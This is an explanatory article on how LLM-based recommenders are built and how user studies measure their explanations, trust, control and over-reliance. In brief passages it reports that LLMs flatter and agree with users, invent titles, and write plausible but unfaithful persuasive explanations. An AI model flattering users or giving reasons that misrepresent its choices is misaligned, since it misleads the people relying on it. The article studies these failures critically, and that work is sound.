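# Testing LLM-based recommenders on people: explanations, control, over-reliance and persuasion

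## How recommenders use language models, and what their users need to judge

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each person from a collection too large to browse, such as the films on a streaming service, the posts in a social feed, the products in a shop or the funds in an investment app. Older systems often gave no reason for their picks, or only a stock line such as "Because you watched" followed by a title. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a reason for each pick, take requests in ordinary language and discuss the options. An LLM-based recommender uses such a model to pick, rank, explain or discuss items, either alone or on top of a conventional recommender. Researchers test these systems on people because a fluent reason can help someone choose well but can also persuade them to make a poor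 choice.

### From past behaviour to a ranked list

A conventional recommender predicts what someone will like from what they and many other people have watched, clicked, bought, rated or skipped. It works in stages because scoring every item in a large catalogue with a good model would take too long. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes the usual order. A fast, rough method first retrieves a small set of candidates. A slower, more accurate model then ranks them by how likely the person is to click on them or spend time with them. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order for business objectives such as variety, fairness and revenue.

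The ranking itself mostly comes down to a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give it in a form equivalent to

score(u, i) = w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + …

Here u is the user and i the item. Each f is a signal, typically the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item, and each w is the weight the platform puts on that signal. The social network X has published code for its main feed that includes this sum. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions for a candidate post, from liking and replying to blocking the author, and gives negative weights to hostile ones such as blocking and reporting. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a report, a post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. The post appears if it outscores enough of the other candidates.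 An honest answer to "why am I seeing this?" would be this calculation, but few people would want to read it, so it is tempting to give them a friendlier explanation instead.

### Where the language model comes in

A recommender can use a language model in five places. The simplest is at the end, where the model explains an item the recommender has already chosen. The model receives the item's title, some facts about the user and a set of instructions, and returns a sentence or two.

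A language model can also write the user profile, turning a log of clicks into a readable list of interests. Meta does this on Instagram, where people can see and edit their interests on a page named Your Algorithm. According to *CLEAR* (2026), which describes the system, the page shows a ranked selection from a larger set of interests. Anything a user adds or removes overrides the model's inferences until the user changes it again.

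LLMs can also interpret requests. Carroll and colleagues let people type what they want to see, and add a term to the sum, which is a weight multiplied by an estimate of how satisfied this user would be with this item, given the request. Having an LLM judge every film for every request would be far too slow, so they had one judge a large sample of films against simulated requests in advance and trained a faster model to imitate it. Because the request is only one term among several, a long history of watching war films can outweigh "no war films" if the platform sets the weight low. The ranked list also continues after the good matches run out. For "Movies with a green ogre", with nearly all the weight on the request, the system returned two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

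An LLM's largest role in a recommender is running the whole conversation. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes conversational recommenders as systems that help people discover, refine and select items through dialogue over several turns. Early ones often followed hand-written scripts and asked for one preference at a time. With an LLM, the user can say almost anything and get a sensible-sounding reply.

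In some systems the language model does the ranking as well. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that turns a member's viewing history into text and feeds it to an LLM with an extra output layer, which scores the entire catalogue in one pass. In a large live test, this ranker beat the one Netflix was already using. It produces scores but no text explaining why it ranked a film first. Li and colleagues mention written explanations only as a possible future use. Any such explanations would come from a different output layer than the scores.

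### One film, from ratings to a sentence

In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) built a film recommender simple enough to follow by hand. It condenses everyone's ratings into a handful of "user types", each with a predicted rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and describes each viewer as a mixture of those types. For example, if a viewer is 50% type A, 30% type B and 20% type C, and those types would rate the science-fiction film *Arrival* at 4.8, 4.2 and 3.0, the viewer's predicted rating is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.26.

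The system then gathers up to twenty films with a predicted rating of at least 4 and draws three at random, with chances proportional to their ratings, instead of simply showing the three highest-scoring films. Since ratings in the pool all lie between 4 and 5, the best film is at most a quarter more likely than the worst to be picked on the first draw. When the pool has twenty films, *Arrival* is shown roughly 15% of the time. Manderlier and colleagues wanted variety, and the number of different films recommended rose from 56 to 95 out of 100.

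A language model is used only at this stage, to write the explanation, and Manderlier and colleagues tried several prompts. In one, the model receives the user types and their weights and is told not to mention the weights or the mathematics. In another, it receives a list of films the viewer has rated highly and looks for connections. It might then write, "You loved *Interstellar*, so the patient wonder of *Arrival* should stay with you." The viewer may well agree, but the recommender never compared the two films, and Manderlier and colleagues point out that explanations from viewing history do not reflect how their model reasons. The explanation also omits the lottery and the fifth of this viewer's profile that belongs to a type lukewarm about the film. Both prompts ask for "measured enthusiasm to spark interest".

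A commercial service has more steps at which an explanation can differ from how the recommendation was computed. Before passing a member's history to GenRec, Li and colleagues drop very short plays, compress binge-watching sessions and cut or summarise older viewing. An explanation that cites a film from years ago may therefore name something the ranker never received. They also train GenRec towards business objectives. Those objectives, or a re-ranking step that favours revenue, can help put a film on the list while its explanation mentions only the viewer's taste.

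In the standard terms, given in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an explanation is plausible if it convinces people or matches the way they would reason, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the decision. The *Interstellar* sentence is plausible but unfaithful. According to *FIRE* (2025), which examined generated explanations for Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp data, fluent text of this kind often offers vague sentiment or generic praise instead of the recommender's actual reasons. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which the text is true of the item but irrelevant to the person. For example, praise for the music in *Arrival* is accurate but doesn't help a viewer who never notices film music.

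The problem remains even when the LLM chooses the film and is then asked why. As Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, the model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to its own workings, and asking for an explanation may change the choice. There is also no dependable way to check the explanation. The usual method is to delete whatever the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes, but an LLM's output can also change from run to run or because of a missing comma.

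### Seven aims that pull against each other

Faithfulness is only one quality to want in an explanation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) set out seven aims for explanations, which later researchers have widely adopted.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Invented line about *Arrival* |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "People whose ratings resemble yours gave this 4.3 out of 5." |
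| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "We assume you like slow science fiction. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | "You gave four stars or more to eight of our last ten suggestions." |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "Clever and moving, but slow, with hardly any action." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "The science-fiction film everyone should see once." |
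| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Quiet alien drama, under two hours." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Tired of scrolling? Here is one good film for tonight." |

Tintarev and Masthoff count a plain description of the item as an explanation, and note that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide even if the system chose the film for other reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether users need the system's real reason depends largely on what they want to do. An accurate description of the film is enough for choosing what to watch tonight. But a viewer who wants to stop getting films like *Arrival* needs the real reason, because if the explanation wrongly cites *Interstellar*, removing that film from the history may hardly change the recommendations.

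The sharpest conflict is between persuading people and helping them decide. Tintarev and Masthoff consider an explanation more effective the less someone's rating changes between reading it and trying the item. If an explanation leads a viewer to expect a film to be a 5 and they rate it 3 after watching, it was very persuasive but off by two points. In four studies of films and cameras, they tailored descriptions to the features each person cared about, expecting this to improve decisions. The tailoring made decisions worse, though it may have left people more satisfied.

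Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, directly measured how slanted explanations affect choices. They asked 129 people to pick one of three unseen films, after using each person's ratings to predict which film would suit them best and which least. Every film came with four short remarks from real reviews, normally two favourable and two unfavourable. When the researchers tilted the remarks in favour of the worst match, its share of choices rose from 32% to 38%. When they tilted them against the best match, its share fell from 40% to 37%, so people chose the two films about equally often under these tilts. Both shifts are small next to margins of error of up to nine percentage points. The middle film moved more, from 28% to 42% with a favourable tilt. The best match was also only a prediction, and with no remarks at all people chose it just 43%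 of the time. Still, the researchers could influence choices just by selecting which real opinions to repeat. Outright falsehoods can also sway people, according to earlier research cited in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026).

Other pairs of aims clash less predictably. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on what people think of how the system works. For example, "we drew this film from a pool of twenty" is transparent but unlikely to inspire trust. People may also find it hard to tell the aims apart. In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020), people rated film explanations on all seven aims. Their ratings for persuasiveness and trust were correlated, while those for transparency and scrutability were distinct. People who say they trust a recommendation may partly mean that the film sounds good.

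### When one model does all the talking

On an ordinary streaming page, a viewer who doubts a recommendation can check other sources, such as the trailer, a synopsis written for every visitor, or strangers' reviews. In a conversation, a single model may select the film, describe it and answer the viewer's doubts about it. If the viewer asks whether *Arrival* drags, the answer comes from the same model that recommended it. A mistake in the description can therefore go uncorrected even after a follow-up question, because nothing else on the screen contradicts it. Such mistakes are plausible, since Li and colleagues report that LLMs without further training recommend popular titles too often and invent titles that are not in the catalogue.

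Herrewijnen and colleagues describe how LLMs tend to agree with users and flatter them, which makes the models' reasons easier to accept. They also cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. The danger is that users over-rely on the recommender, following a bad recommendation when they could have done better without it. Conversation could also reduce over-reliance, since a viewer can ask for the case against a film. There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger. Mahmud and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of how people experience conversational recommenders and found that evaluations seldom address the problems LLMs bring, such as long-winded answers and uncertainty about what the answers are based on.

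Tests on people therefore need to measure three things. The first is whether users understand why an item was recommended or only feel that they do. The second is whether they rely on the recommender appropriately, following good suggestions and rejecting bad ones when both are worded equally confidently. The third is whether correcting a profile or typing a request changes the list or only makes users feel in control.

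## How understanding, trust, control and reliance are measured

The easiest way to learn whether people understand, trust or feel in control of a recommender is to ask them, and most researchers do. Some things, such as whether a conversation was pleasant, can hardly be measured any other way. But people can believe they understood a recommendation and still be wrong about why they got it. Researchers therefore also give people tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting what the recommender will do next or deciding whether to follow advice that may be wrong.

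### Questionnaires

Pu, Chen and Hu (2011) presented ResQue, a widely used questionnaire for recommenders, in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*. Users rate its 32 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover fifteen constructs, which are things like trust that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from answers. Pu and colleagues arrange the constructs in four layers, from what users notice to what they intend to do.

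| Layer | Construct | Sample statement from ResQue |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived qualities | Accuracy | "The items recommended to me matched my interests." |
| | Novelty | "The items recommended to me are novel." |
| | Diversity | "The items recommended to me are diverse." |
| | Interface adequacy | "The labels of the recommender interface are clear." |
| | Explanation | "The recommender explains why the products are recommended to me." |
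| | Information sufficiency | "The information provided for the recommended items is sufficient …" |
| | Interaction adequacy | "The recommender allows me to tell what I like/dislike." |
| Beliefs | Ease of use | "I easily found the recommended items." |
| | Control | "I feel in control of modifying my taste profile." |
| | Transparency | "I understood why the items were recommended to me." |
| | Usefulness | "The recommender gave me good suggestions." |
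| Attitudes | Satisfaction | "Overall, I am satisfied with the recommender." |
| | Confidence and trust | "The recommender can be trusted." |
| Intentions | Use | "I will use this recommender again." |
| | Purchase | "I would buy the items recommended, given the opportunity." |

To test the questionnaire, Pu and colleagues had 239 people, mostly in their twenties, look for a product on a site of their choice, often Amazon or YouTube, and then rate the site. They started with 43 statements and dropped those whose answers did not fit with the rest. This makes a questionnaire consistent, but customers could still give perfectly consistent answers to the four statements about trust when a shop's recommendations are bad.

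Pu and colleagues also estimated how strongly answers on each construct depended on answers on the others, with 0 meaning no link. Transparency had a link of 0.22 with explanation and 0.21 with accuracy. People who felt that the recommendations suited them were more inclined to say they understood the reasons for them, and this mattered about as much as noticing an explanation. A better algorithm could therefore raise the transparency score even if it explained nothing to users.

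Trust depended far more on usefulness (0.69) than on transparency (0.14), and it predicted the intention to buy (0.66). A high trust score is therefore good for a shop, whether or not it is good for the customers. The evidence for these links is limited because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, the direction of each link came from theory, and nobody checked whether people who said they would buy something actually bought it.

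*CRS-Que* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends ResQue to conversational recommenders by adding constructs for the conversation. The researchers tried it on two systems, one for exploring music and one for buying a phone. The statements below come from its predecessor, which Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) published in *Key Qualities of Conversational Recommender Systems* and tested on a music chatbot.

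| Conversation construct | Sample statement from the forerunner of CRS-Que |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | "The music chatbot is interested in what I am saying." |
| Understanding | "The music chatbot understands what I say." |
| Adaptability | "The music chatbot adapts continuously to my preferences." |
| Response quality | "Most of the chatbot's responses make sense." |
| Rapport | "The music chatbot cares about me." |
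| Humanness | "The music chatbot behaves like a human." |

"Understanding" here means users' sense that the chatbot understands them, while their own understanding of the recommender still comes under transparency. In the 2021 test, with 173 people, those who felt the chatbot adapted to them also felt more in control, and those who felt in control trusted it more. People who noticed more explanation also reported more rapport. LLMs are good at sounding attentive and adaptable, so they might raise the scores for control and trust without giving users more influence over the recommendations.

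*Navigating User Experience of ChatGPT-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. In the study, 100 people used ChatGPT to find five books and five jobs. Everyone did both tasks (a within-subjects comparison), but each person was randomly assigned either to receive a ready-made opening prompt or to write their own (a between-subjects comparison). The ready-made prompt told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time, adjust its suggestions to the answers and help compare the options. People who got it gave higher ratings for transparency, explainability, adaptability and ease of use, even though it did not ask ChatGPT to say how it chose. Answering sensible questions first may simply make the suggestions feel less mysterious.

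*Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) sets out a framework that helps researchers work out where an effect comes from. The first step is a feature that researchers can change, such as the algorithm or the explanations. The second is perception, meaning whether users notice the difference. The third is experience, meaning how users judge the system, the process of choosing and the item they chose. The fourth is behaviour, such as browsing or rating. Personal characteristics, such as knowledge of films, and the situation, such as what someone is looking for that day, can affect both experience and behaviour.

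If a streaming service adds explanations and people keep watching the same films, they may not have read the explanations, or they may have read them and not cared. Questions about perception can distinguish these cases. Knijnenburg and colleagues measured perception with statements such as "The recommended items were relevant", and experience with several kinds of statement, including "I make better choices with the system", "I changed my mind several times before making a decision" and "I like the items I've chosen". They also included negative statements, such as "The system is useless", which help identify people who agree with everything.

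Behaviour can be as ambiguous as opinions. In four field trials and two controlled experiments, Knijnenburg and colleagues found that less browsing could be a sign that users considered the system more effective. A company that looked only at click counts might have concluded that these users were losing interest.

Even a long questionnaire may capture only one overall opinion. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, recruited 124 crowd workers to rate transcripts of conversations about films on the 18 constructs of CRS-Que. The ratings for satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy were so closely correlated that they amounted to a single rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. The raters were reading other people's conversations, so they had less to go on than a real user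 would. In the ResQue survey, where people rated a site they had used themselves, trust had a correlation of 0.74 with usefulness but only 0.26 with control, so users do seem to make some distinctions. Still, when a study finds higher trust, satisfaction and usefulness, all three results may reflect the same effect.

### What studies of conversational recommenders have measured

Mahmud and colleagues found that the 23 studies in their review measured 71 different qualities. Satisfaction was the most common, measured in 18 studies, followed by personalisation in nine and usefulness in seven. Only six measured trust. Twenty-one studies used people's own reports, typically a questionnaire at the end, and 12 recorded behaviour. Three used interviews, diaries or other open-ended answers, and two had outsiders rate the conversations. Thirteen used an established questionnaire or other published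 method. The others used their own questions or barely described where their questions came from, which makes their results hard to compare.

The behavioural measures were mostly ones such as the number of turns, conversation length, task completion and how many recommendations users accepted. Acceptance rates are of little use for studying over-reliance because they rise whether people follow good recommendations or bad ones. Mahmud and colleagues say researchers still need to study how users detect and respond to false recommendations.

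A single questionnaire at the end also misses how opinions change during a conversation. Someone might lose trust in a recommender when it suggests a film that does not exist, then regain it after an apology, and could end with the same trust score as someone who never saw a mistake. Mahmud and colleagues found only two studies of LLM-based systems, and neither measured trust or satisfaction turn by turn. They also say neither followed users beyond one session, but elsewhere they describe one of the two as a three-week diary study, so this gap may be smaller than it seems.

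### Predicting what the recommender will do

A prediction task tests understanding more directly. The researcher asks people what the recommender would do if something changed, then makes that change and runs the recommender to check. For the film recommender that suggested *Arrival* with the line about loving *Interstellar*, participants could look at the viewer's ratings, the recommended films and the explanation, then say whether the system would still recommend *Arrival* if the viewer had never rated *Interstellar*. The researcher would then delete that rating, rerun the system and mark their answers.

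Someone who believed the explanation would probably predict that *Arrival* disappears. If it stays, the explanation has made them worse at predicting the system, even though they might agree that they "understood why the items were recommended". Asking for both the prediction and the rating lets researchers see when people only feel that they understand.

When participants predict whether a change will affect the list of recommendations, researchers should include similar numbers of changes that do and do not affect it. If only two of twenty changes do, a participant can get 90% right by always answering "no change". Researchers also need a group that sees no explanation, because people can guess some answers without one, such as that a science-fiction fan will get science fiction. An LLM's output varies between runs, so researchers may also have to run each version many times and ask participants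 how often a given film would appear.

Control can be measured in much the same way. Perceived control is the control users report having, and steerability is how far their requests change the list. Suppose four of a viewer's ten recommendations are war films, and only one is left after the viewer types "no war films". Lists also change without requests, so the researcher needs to compare this drop with the change for similar viewers who made no request. If their lists went from four war films to three, the request accounts for only two of the three missing films.

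Users can rarely compare the list they got with the one they would have got without using a control, because they don't see the second list. The ResQue questionnaire item "The recommender allows me to modify my taste profile" doesn't help much, because people could truthfully agree with it even if the profile page had no effect on the ranking.

### Rating an item before and after trying it

*The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008) describes a test that Bilgic and Mooney proposed for measuring effectiveness. A person rates an item from its explanation alone, tries it, and then rates it again. The gap is the first rating minus the second. A positive average gap means that the explanation oversells the item, and a negative one means that it undersells it.

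The average gap can be zero even when an explanation misleads every viewer. Suppose the explanation leads one viewer to expect a 5 and another to expect a 1, and both give the film a 3. The gaps are +2 and −2, which average to zero. A good result therefore also requires a small spread in the gaps and a strong positive correlation between expected and actual ratings.

The correlation detects bland explanations. If every film sounds like a 3, and the films turn out to average a 3, people aren't misled much but can't tell which film to pick. Conversely, an explanation that adds exactly one point to every film oversells them all but keeps their order. It would still lead people to the best film on the list, though some of them might have been better off watching nothing.

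The average gap also depends on who chooses the films. If participants watch only the ones that sounded best, it will tend to be positive even when the explanations are honest, because the films with the highest first ratings include many that people happened to overestimate. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the films, or at least compare the gap with the one they get from a neutral description.

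The test is slow because watching a film takes about two hours. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* suggests letting people read other users' reviews instead. That is much quicker, but the reviews may be biased, and then the gap partly measures how far the explanation and the reviews disagree. Jobs and investments are even harder to test, because it can take years to find out whether one was a good choice.

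### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Having people rate an item twice works well for matters of taste, where each person is the judge, but measuring over-reliance requires cases in which researchers know the recommendation is wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers. They gave 77 people three kinds of task (solving a quiz, summarising an article and planning a trip) and checked to what extent the errors appeared in their final answers. Liu and colleagues stress that reliance is observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude.

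A common design has three stages. Participants make an initial choice without help, see the system's advice, and then make a final choice. Researchers can calculate two ratios from this:

correction rate = wrong first choices put right after right advice ÷ all wrong first choices followed by right advice

resistance rate = right first choices kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first choices followed by wrong advice

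Suppose 100 people each choose between two laptops, one of which clearly suits the needs they were given. Forty choose the wrong laptop and then get the right advice, and 30 of these switch, so the correction rate is 30 ÷ 40 = 75%. Another 20 choose the right laptop and then get the wrong advice, and 8 of these stick with their choice, so the resistance rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. For the remaining 40, the advice matches their first choice, so we learn little about their reliance.

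Someone who always follows the advice has a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. High scores on both indicate appropriate reliance, because people can reach them only by telling good advice from bad.

This design asks people to choose before they see the recommendation, which may make them think harder, or defend their choice more stubbornly, than they would in a shop that shows the recommendation first. Researchers can instead show some people the advice straight away and give others no advice, but then they can't tell who changed their mind. The design also needs a right answer, which researchers can supply for products by giving everyone the same requirements, such as a maximum weight and price. But then they are no longer studying how people choose for themselves.

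#### A worked example: more persuasive, but no more discerning

In an invented example, a shop's chatbot recommends one of two laptops to customers who had all been leaning towards the other one. Adding an explanation makes customers 15 percentage points more likely to follow the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. With or without the explanation, they follow right advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so by this measure they are no better at telling the two apart.

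| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who follow right advice | 70% | 85% |
| Customers who follow wrong advice | 50% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if 80% of recommendations are right | 66% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if 40% of recommendations are right | 58% | 55% |

Customers decide correctly when they follow right advice or reject wrong advice. If 80% of the recommendations are right, the share of correct decisions without an explanation is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. With the explanation it is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75. If 40% are right, the explanation lowers the share from 0.58 to 0.55.

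More generally, let p be the share of recommendations that are right. The explanation gains 15 percentage points in those cases and loses 15 in all the others, so

change in correct decisions = 0.15p − 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15(2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 0.5. On average, the explanation helps when p is higher and does harm when p is lower, even though its effect on each customer is the same. By contrast, an explanation that made customers follow right advice 15 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points less often would raise the share of correct decisions by 15 points for any p.

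A chatbot can be accurate overall and still not exceed the break-even point, because p only covers cases in which the customer and the chatbot disagree. Suppose a customer and a chatbot would each pick the right laptop 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chatbot alone is right in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and the customer alone is right in another 16%. When they disagree, the chatbot is therefore right only half the time, so the explanation has no benefit on average despite the chatbot's 80% accuracy.

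Mistakes can also differ in cost. Suppose a customer loses three times as much when an explanation leads them away from the right laptop as they save when it leads them to it. The explanation then breaks even only at p = 0.75.

Researchers decide how often the advice in their study is wrong, and they often need many wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance. Any persuasive text can seem helpful when most of the advice is right and harmful when most of it is wrong. Separate results for right and wrong advice let readers work out what would happen at a real system's accuracy.

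#### What a trust score leaves out

The customers in this example would probably report the same rise in trust at either level of accuracy, because the explanation affects them the same way. Their trust scores would not show that the explanation improves decisions at one level and worsens them at the other.

Checking whether people's trust matches a recommender's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they can tell when it is wrong. Suppose two people choose between two options each time, using a recommender that is right 80% of the time. Both follow 80% of its advice, and both might say they trust it about 80%. One picks which recommendations to follow at random and decides correctly in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The other follows every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one, and so decides correctly every time.

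Reliance ratios also do not show how people reached their decision. Someone may accept a recommendation after checking it carefully or without reading it. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting as well, and found that some patterns, such as pasting whole answers, were associated with more over-reliance. Such records could eventually help researchers spot over-reliance in conversations where nobody has planted an error.

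### Preregistration, real stakes and attention checks

A good measure can still give a misleading result if researchers choose how to analyse it after seeing the data. With preregistration, they publish their hypotheses, main measures, number of participants and rules for excluding people before they begin. Preregistration matters particularly for long questionnaires. Suppose an explanation has no effect and researchers test it on 18 constructs, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the answers were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. A halo effect lowers this chance because it makes the answers move together, but then one false alarm may come with several others that seem to confirm it.

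Rules about whom to exclude can also make a large difference. Jin and colleagues recruited 265 people to test the music chatbot, then removed 38 who had taken extremely long and 54 who had failed attention checks, more than a third of the total. Such rules are reasonable, but researchers who set them after the study could unintentionally choose the ones that give the result they hoped for.

A study has real stakes when participants lose something by making a bad decision. Zhang and Chen paid people £1.50 for a session of about 20 minutes, in which they put five jobs on a wish list but did not have to apply for any. When people are paid a flat fee, checking a recommendation takes time, but following a bad one doesn't reduce their pay. Over-reliance may therefore look worse in such studies than it would be among people spending their own money. Researchers can add stakes by paying a bonus for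 each correct decision, or by giving people money that they can keep or spend on the recommended product. Liu and colleagues paid $25 and warned participants that they might get less if they did not take the tasks seriously. This encourages effort, but it is a weaker incentive than paying for correct answers.

Attention checks identify people who answer without reading. Jin and colleagues asked participants to pick out an odd number, and checked their answers for repetitive patterns and contradictions. Müller and colleagues also included a deliberately poor conversation in each batch and removed raters who did not notice it was worse than the others. This second check is more informative because it shows whether people's ratings depend on quality.

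Removing participants who fail attention checks makes sense when the aim is to measure opinions, because random answers hide real differences. It is riskier in a study of over-reliance, because people who click through a survey without reading may also accept bad recommendations without reading them, and real services have many such users. Researchers can address this by reporting results both with and without these participants.

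## Experiments in which people rate explanations

In most experiments on LLM-written explanations, people see a recommendation with a short text beneath it and rate how far they agree with statements such as "The text helps me to trust the recommendation." Different groups get different texts, and researchers compare the average ratings. These experiments show fairly consistently that people like explanations that mention something familiar, such as a film they have seen. The experiments are much less useful for finding out whether people notice false explanations.

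### Mentioning films people have seen

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, ran a preregistered experiment with 759 people in the United States. Participants marked which of ten popular films they had seen. For each film they had seen, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had picked a film to recommend and up to three alternatives in case they had already seen the first choice. The researchers randomly split participants into three groups. One saw recommendations without explanations, another saw them with generic explanations that described each film's attractions, and the third saw them with contextualised explanations that linked each film to ones the participant had seen. Both kinds of explanation were limited to 100 words.

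| Average rating from 1 to 7 | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive needs (transparency, trust, scrutability) | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Affective needs (persuasiveness, satisfaction) | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Utilitarian needs (effectiveness, efficiency, helpfulness) | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Contextualised explanations scored highest in every row, but only the gains in cognitive needs and willingness to watch exceeded about 0.2 points. Generic explanations scored no higher than no explanation on the three kinds of need, and people who read them were less willing to watch the film than people who read no explanation.

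Some of these differences are less certain than they look. The 759 participants gave 2,740 ratings, and the main test treated each rating as if it came from a different person, so someone who gave everything a 6 counted several times. When Feng and colleagues ran an analysis that allowed for this, contextualised explanations still scored higher than no explanation on cognitive needs (by 0.42 points, standard error 0.10) and on willingness to watch (by 0.28, standard error 0.13). Their advantages on the other two rows could have been due to chance, and so could the harm from generic explanations.

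A high score means little by itself, so we can learn about the explanations only from the differences between groups. The group without explanations had an average score for cognitive needs well above the scale's midpoint of 4, even though one of the statements was "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on." These participants may have had the film's plot summary in mind, or they may just have been agreeable.

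Even those differences may have several causes. The generic explanation for *Interstellar* called the film "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the contextualised one compared it to *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. A reader who disliked the generic text's jokes would have rated it lower whether or not it was personal. The system also had data only on which films people had seen, not whether they had liked them, so it could recommend *Interstellar* for its similarity to *Inception* to someone who had hated *Inception*.

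#### Who gained most

In the study by Feng and colleagues, people who found recommenders useful, or who watched more films, gave higher ratings on average across all three groups, including the one without explanations. This doesn't establish their claim that the benefits were greatest among people who were more engaged and trusted the system more.

Suppose enthusiasts rate a recommendation 5.4 without an explanation and 5.8 with one, while sceptics rate it 4.8 and 5.2. Enthusiasts give higher ratings in both conditions, but both groups gain 0.4 points. To show that enthusiasts gain more, researchers have to test whether the difference between conditions is larger for them. The published analysis doesn't include that test, but it does test whether engaged people benefited more when the system drew on more of their viewing history. Most of those results were indistinguishable from zero, and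 the other two suggested that engaged people benefited slightly less.

The researchers also interviewed 30 participants. Some said that references to films they had seen made them trust the recommendation, and one said, "Sometimes too much is overwhelming." Many said they wouldn't watch a film that was not their type, whatever the explanation. The interviews also showed that many had rated the film and the text together, though the researchers had asked them to rate only the text. A smaller experiment with 140 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave broadly similar results.

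### A true reason against a familiar one

In that experiment, an LLM picked the films, so there was no separate calculation to compare the explanations with. The film recommender built by Manderlier and colleagues, which predicts ratings from a mixture of user types, makes the comparison possible. Its arithmetic is simple enough to write as

X ≈ WH

X is a large, mostly empty table of ratings, with a row for each film and a column for each viewer. W has a column of predicted film ratings for each user type, and H has a column of type weights for each viewer. The researchers fitted five user types to 3.9 million ratings of 100 films. Most of the ratings came from a public dataset, but 440 students and staff at the University of Mons in Belgium supplied ten each.

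An LLM then turned the numbers into text in two steps. First, it received each column of W as a list of titles, genres and predicted ratings, and described the type in at most 100 words. It named one type "The Epic Enthusiast" for liking films such as *Braveheart*, and another "The Dark Explorer" for liking films such as *Joker*. Then it used the types and the viewer's weights to write an explanation of at most two sentences.

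The final explanation leaves out much of the calculation. A hundred predicted ratings are condensed into a paragraph, and then five paragraphs and five weights are condensed into a sentence or two. The first prompt also included an instruction to make the types sound distinct, which may have exaggerated the differences between them. One viewer read that *Forrest Gump* "might interest you as it blends an epic and emotional story". This text comes from the real calculation, but it doesn't show that the system uses types.

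Of the 440 people, 326 came back to rate three recommendations each. One group got no explanations, and the others got explanations based on the model's numbers, films they had rated highly, or both. People generally responded favorably, with a median answer of 4 out of 5 for every question in every group.

People rated explanations based on their own history as more transparent than those based on the model's numbers. This was true for understanding both why the system had recommended the film and "in broad terms, how the recommendation system works". The second result is odd, because the recommender never compares a film with the ones a viewer has liked. The evidence for both results is weak, because the p-values were 0.037 and 0.044 and eight questions were tested.

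To judge the size of such differences, Manderlier and colleagues used a measure called Cliff's delta:

delta = chance that a rating from group A is higher − chance that a rating from group B is higher

Delta compares two ratings drawn at random, one from each group. If A's rating is higher 40% of the time, B's is higher 30% of the time and the rest are ties, delta is 0.10. All the significant differences in this experiment were in the range researchers conventionally call negligible or small.

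People found explanations that combined both sources less satisfying than either of the simpler kinds and less helpful for making an informed decision. Their comments suggest why each kind fell short. Several people felt that the text based on the model's numbers could have applied to any film or viewer. The history-based text repeated the same titles because the system had only ten ratings per person. Some people couldn't see how the films in the combined text were related.

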